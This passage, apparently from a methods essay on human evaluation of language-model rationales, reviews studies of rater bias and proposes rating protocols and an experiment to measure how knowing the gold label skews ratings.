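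This scoring can turn one biased vote into a large error. Suppose two raters think that a rationale justifies its answer and adds some information, while the third disagrees. The rationale scores 2. If one of the first two switches to "no" because they can't accept the answer, the score falls to −1, a drop of three points on a scale that spans only four.

The warning also required raters to ignore logical and grammatical mistakes in the rationale. The researchers defined support loosely, as describing something related to the answer. A rater who followed these instructions would accept a bad argument as long as it was about the stated answer. That may reduce disagreement bias, but the resulting score measures something weaker than label support.

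Raters judged four sets of rationales for the same 230 questions. They scored the human rationales highest, followed by gold-conditioned rationales from a T5 language model, then rationales that a T5 model wrote after choosing its own answer, and then those it wrote before choosing. Only the last two sets could defend wrong answers, so disagreement bias may have lowered their scores. However, the automatic REV score, which can be positive for a wrong answer, put the four sets in the same order, at 0.79, 0.78, 0.58 and 0.56. This suggests that the model's rationales for its own answers were worse. The evidence is not conclusive because the researchers trained the scoring models only on gold labels, which may have made REV favor correct answers too. Every rater got the warning, so the study can't show how much it helped.

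Changing the question may work better than adding a warning. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five methods of explaining models that classify film reviews and personal incomes. In the study, 32 undergraduates rated how well explanations revealed the reasons for the model's behavior. Their ratings did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions, which is evidence against a large disagreement bias, at least for this question. A student can find a prediction absurd and still think the explanation shows why the model made it.

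These explanations were not free-text rationales, though, and a study with 32 students could have missed a moderate effect. Even if the ratings were free of disagreement bias, they did not predict how well an explanation helped students work out the model's answers to altered inputs.

### Showing the correct answer beside the model's rationale

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, took the opposite approach and gave raters the correct answer. They mainly wanted to know whether an explanation helps people predict a model's answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find.

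For comparison, the researchers also collected plausibility ratings of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Raters saw a question, the correct answer and several explanations, and judged whether each explanation justified the correct answer. They could choose "yes", "moderate" for an explanation with errors or gaps but some useful content, or "no" for one that was false or did not justify the correct answer. The instructions included five examples:

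| Question | Answer given as correct | Explanation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is frost common at some college commencements? | Yes | Some take place in December, so yes | Yes |
| Are there more US states than months in a year? | Yes | 50 states is more than 13 months, so yes | Moderate |
| Is hydrogen's atomic number squared more than the number of Spice Girls? | Yes | 1 squared is 1, and there are 3 Spice Girls, so no | Moderate |
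| Would a pear sink in water? | No | Pears are denser than water, and denser objects float, so no | No |
| Would a pear sink in water? | No | Pears are usually green or yellow, so no | No |

Only the Spice Girls explanation reaches a different answer from the one given as correct, yet it is rated "moderate". The comment beside it corrects the number of Spice Girls from three to five, but not the conclusion. The answer given as correct is wrong, because 1 is less than 5, and the researchers gave the answer as "no" when they used the same question in a prompt. They probably meant "no" here too. In that case, the explanation has a right conclusion and one wrong number, like the one about 13 months.

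A rater who trusted the printed answer would have learned that an explanation for the opposite answer can earn partial credit. But under the written definitions, most such explanations should get "no". The models got about 24% of the StrategyQA questions wrong, so raters may have faced this problem for about one in four explanations.

In this protocol, a low score for the couch rationale is accurate, because the rater has to judge whether the rationale justifies "bed", and it doesn't. Reporting that score as the quality of the model's reasoning for "couch" would be a mistake.

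The same issue affects the study's main finding about plausibility. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between an explanation's plausibility and how accurately people could use it to predict the model's other answers. By comparison, different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.39. They conclude that training models to win human approval may not make explanations more informative about the model.

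Asking raters about the correct answer may have contributed to the low correlation. One of the researchers' sample explanations is that an elephant weighs about one pound and so could not easily defeat a macaque. This is a terrible justification of the correct answer, but it would help a reader predict that the model would also answer that an elephant would lose to a tiger. The explanation would have scored better if raters had judged how well it supported the model's own answer, though raters who also considered whether it was true would still have marked it down.

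The researchers also took questions the model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had not chosen. People's predictions of the model's answers to related questions were right only 38.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% when it explained its own choice. This is direct evidence that a rationale for an assigned answer can be a poor guide to what the model would do.

### Hiding the label

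Another option is to hide the label, so that raters can't react to it, and ask them which answer the rationale points to. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) did this in *UNIREX*, using a model trained to classify a text and highlight the words that matter to its prediction. Five people read 50 sentences from film reviews with those words highlighted and guessed whether the model had classified each sentence as positive or negative. In a second study, people saw the predicted label and rated how well the highlights matched it.

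The table includes two versions of UNIREX and two rival methods, SGT+P and A2R+P. The correct guess was the gold label in the no-highlight and human-highlight rows, and the model's prediction in the others.

| Highlights | Right guesses | Confidence (1–4) | Match with the label (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 3.02 | – |
| Human | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, separate highlighting model | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
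| SGT+P | 80.8% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX, gradient-based highlights | 72.0% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |

People shown A2R+P's highlights guessed its label less often than they would have by tossing a coin. The model often predicted the wrong sentiment but highlighted words that a person might use to justify the right one. People gave the right sentiment rather than the model's prediction, and they were more confident than with any other model's highlights.

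A2R+P's low score was appropriate because its highlights did not fit its predictions. But under this protocol, useless highlights could also score well if the model's predictions were usually right, because people identified the correct sentiment 92% of the time without any highlights (first row). Hiding the label prevents raters from reacting to it, but their own answers still affect the result, as they did in the experiments by González and colleagues.

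Researchers could hide the question as well, but free-text rationales usually reveal their label. The protocol is more useful for finding rationales that support an answer other than their stated label. *REV* includes a question about where there is likely to be more than one desk drawer. The model answered "desk", but its rationale ends by placing the drawers "in office". A reader who hadn't seen the label would guess "office", while one who had might not notice the mismatch.

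### Do rationales help people answer?

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how rationales changed people's answers instead of collecting opinions about quality. They used StrategyQA and the multiple-choice dataset OpenBookQA because people already did better than models on CommonsenseQA and natural language inference. Five people answered each question, read a rationale from one of three models and answered again. The researchers then compared the majority answers before and after.

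| Before | After | Category | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Right | Right | Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Right or wrong | Wrong | Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |

A rationale can be useful without being true. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, and the correct answer was yes. The rationale dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but it still led people to the right answer. Another rationale correctly described Apollo as the god of the sun and the arts and Baldur as the god of light and peace, but people still answered wrongly when asked whether the two had similar interests.

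The "not useful" figure counts both questions that people got wrong because of the rationale and questions they would have got wrong anyway. On StrategyQA, the majority was right in 65% of cases after reading the rationale. Before reading it, the majority was right in at least 47% of cases, and in as many as 82% if every "not useful" rationale turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rationales could have done anything from raising accuracy by 18 points to lowering it by 17. A study with this design should report right-to-wrong and wrong-to-wrong cases separately.

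The 2026 study of document question answering and the 2025 experiment by Palta and colleagues are clearer evidence that explanations of wrong answers can persuade people who don't have the correct answer.

Joshi and colleagues found a related effect when they gave people new questions similar to the original one. After reading a rationale from the "not useful" group, people often did worse on the new questions than before. The "not useful" cases did not cluster on questions the model had missed, so rationales for wrong answers were not the main reason people ended up wrong in this study.

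The researchers measured this association with Theil's U, which is 0 if knowing whether the model was right doesn't help predict a rationale's category, and 1 if it predicts the category perfectly. On StrategyQA, U was 0.11 for GPT-3 and only 0.005 for the smallest model. Much of the harm may have come from rationales that were confusing regardless of whether the model's answer was right.

Whenever a protocol hides the gold label, the rationale can persuade raters to change their answer, and researchers can detect this only if they recorded each rater's own answer before showing the rationale.

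High ratings don't guarantee usefulness. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of GPT-2 to write rationales, one of which also learned to classify answers. Three of the researchers rated 200 samples per dataset, and the team tested whether the rationales helped a separate BERT model answer the questions.

On ECQA, raters found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the writing-only model's rationales and 10.7% of the other model's. But BERT's accuracy was almost the same with either set, at 46.0% and 46.8%, up from 33.8% without rationales. On e-SNLI, both sets made BERT slightly worse. The researchers suggest that invented details, which raters penalise, may give a classifier useful context. The study shows that ratings can fail to predict how useful rationales are to a classifier, but not that the same is true for people, because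 BERT may benefit from cues that a person would find unhelpful.

### Separate questions for truth, support and correctness

Kunz and colleagues asked five yes-or-no questions about each rationale instead of using a single quality score. The questions were whether the rationale was well formed, supported the label, was factually correct, gave a valid line of reasoning and added new information.

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) also used yes-or-no judgments but arranged them in a sequence. Raters checked whether an explanation stated a choice and a reason, then whether it met six standards such as grammar, coherence and conciseness. They judged the plausibility of its evidence only if it passed every earlier check. The dataset kept explanations of wrong answers. The two human raters agreed closely, scoring 0.86 and 0.88 on a measure designed for this rubric.

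The sequence saves time but loses information that matters for disagreement bias. Language models' explanations failed mostly because they were too wordy, and for those explanations nobody went on to judge the evidence. It is better to ask every question about every rationale. For the couch example, the questions could be:

| Quality | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "Look only at the statements in the explanation. Are they true?" | All true, some false, all false, can't tell |
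| Label support | "Suppose all the statements were true. How strong a reason would they give for answering 'couch'?" | None, weak, fairly strong, strong |
| Correctness | "How likely is it that 'couch' is the correct answer?" | 0% to 100% |
| Faults | "What, if anything, is missing or wrong in the explanation?" | Free text |

A careful rater might mark the couch rationale "all true", rate its support for the answer "weak" because it ignores the flight, and give "couch" a 20% chance of being correct. For the earlier rationale that a frisbee is lighter than air and so must be in the air during play, the same rater might choose "all false", "strong" and 95%. A single rating could make the two rationales look equally good, even though their flaws are different.

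The correctness question lets raters record any objection to the answer. This may make them less inclined to lower the support score, but that still needs testing. The support question is better without words such as "good", "convincing" and "justify", because raters can reasonably take them to cover truth or correctness as well.

Researchers must also decide whether to show the other answer options. If raters see "bed", they can check whether the rationale gives a reason to prefer "couch", but they may also become more certain that "couch" is wrong. The GPT-3 study hid the options for this reason. If a study is about choosing between options, it makes sense to show them and extend the support question to "answering 'couch' and not one of the other options".

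### Rate first, reveal the gold label afterwards

The order of the questions determines what can influence each answer. A practical sequence is:

1. The rater reads the question, chooses an answer and states how confident they are.
2. The rater sees the stated label and the rationale, and judges support and correctness.
3. The form saves these ratings and blocks further changes.
4. The rater sees the gold label and gives a second set of ratings, with a reason for any change.

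The first support rating should be reported as label support, because the answer key can't have affected it. The second rating shows how the key changes the same person's judgment. It probably understates the effect of showing the key from the start, since people may not want to contradict a score they have just given. Revealing all the gold labels at the end of the session is also better, because raters who learn after each question that the stated label was wrong will soon start to distrust the next one.

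Having raters answer before they see the rationale could increase the bias that researchers want to measure, because people who commit to an answer may defend it. One of the 2025 studies of AI advice found that people changed their answers less often if they had spent longer on them. To check for this effect, researchers can collect answers from a random half of the raters a few days before showing them the rationale, though some of those raters will have changed their minds by then.

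For truth ratings, raters should instead judge the statements before they see the question, as in the two-stage form of the GPT-3 study. But the rationale may then influence their own answer to the question. The simplest solution is to have one group rate truth without seeing the question and another group follow the sequence above.

### An experiment to measure the bias

To measure how much knowing the gold label changes ratings, researchers need different people to rate the same rationales with and without it. They could take 100 questions with undisputed gold labels and have a model write two rationales for each, one for the gold label and one for a wrong option. They would randomly assign raters to two groups. Both would see the stated label and the rationale, but only one would be told which label is gold.

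All raters would answer each question before reading anything else. Each rater would see only one of the two rationales for a question, but would rate rationales for both right and wrong labels over the session. Raters should stay in the same group throughout, because someone who has seen several answers marked wrong will be suspicious of unmarked ones.

Suppose that the support scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, have the following averages. All numbers in this example are invented.

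| Stated label | Gold label hidden | Gold label shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.78 | 0.82 | +0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.62 | 0.41 | −0.21 |

The effect of interest is the interaction, which is the difference between the two changes:

(0.41 − 0.62) − (0.82 − 0.78) = −0.25

Showing raters the gold label widens the gap between their ratings of rationales for right and wrong labels from 0.16 to 0.41. Both groups rated the same texts, so the quality of the rationales can't explain the increase. The original gap of 0.16 may exist because the rationales for wrong labels were worse, or because raters rejected some of those labels without help.

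An effect of this size would distort comparisons between models. If two models wrote equally good rationales but answered 90% and 60% of questions correctly, showing raters the gold label would widen the more accurate model's lead in ratings from about 0.05 to 0.12.

A regression can estimate the interaction while allowing for differences between raters and items:

rating = β₀ + β₁W + β₂G + β₃(W × G) + rater effect + question effect + rationale effect + error

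W is 1 if the stated label is wrong and 0 if it is right. G is 1 if the rater sees the gold label and 0 if not. In the invented example, β₀ is 0.78, β₁ is −0.16, β₂ is 0.04 and β₃ is −0.25. Adding all four gives 0.41, the score for a wrong label with the gold label shown. The rater effect accounts for strict and lenient raters, and the other two effects account for hard questions and poor rationales.

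Some raters will also react more strongly to wrong labels than others, and the gold label will change the scores of some rationales more than others. The regression should allow for both kinds of variation, or the estimate of β₃ will look more precise than it is. Since the steps on the rating scale may not be equal, researchers should check the result with an ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the options.

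The raters' own answers allow a second analysis, within the group that didn't see the gold label:

rating = α + δD + rater effect + rationale effect + error

D is 1 if the rater had chosen a different answer from the stated label. A negative δ means raters who disagreed with a label gave the same rationale lower scores than raters who agreed. δ estimates the disagreement bias that would occur in an ordinary rating study with no answer key. It is weaker evidence than the interaction because researchers can't assign opinions at random. Raters who reject a label may also know more about the subject and notice more real faults.

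The experiment need not be expensive. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, about 385 ratings in each of the four cells would give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.10. A real study might need more, because this calculation ignores similarities between ratings by the same person or of the same item. Raters in REV earned eight cents per item. At that rate, all 1,540 ratings would cost about $125, although raters should earn more for a form with more questions.

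### How much of the drop is justified?

Suppose the experiment finds the drop of 0.21 in ratings for wrong labels. The raters were judging how well the rationale supports the label, so the drop is justified only where the gold label helped them notice a real gap in the argument.

To estimate that part, researchers could recruit careful judges who take no part in the main experiment. The judges would list the gaps in both rationales for each question and score both against the same list. Suppose that, in the invented example, they give the rationales for wrong labels an average score of 0.55. Raters who didn't see the gold label would then have been too generous by 0.07, and those who did would have been too harsh by 0.14. One third of the drop would be a correction and two thirds an overreaction.

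The judges will know many of the answers, so their scores may be biased too. As a further check, researchers can take each fault that raters found in a rationale for a wrong label and look for it in the matching rationale for the right label. For example, if raters penalised the couch rationale for ignoring the flight, researchers can check whether they also penalised the bed rationale for this.
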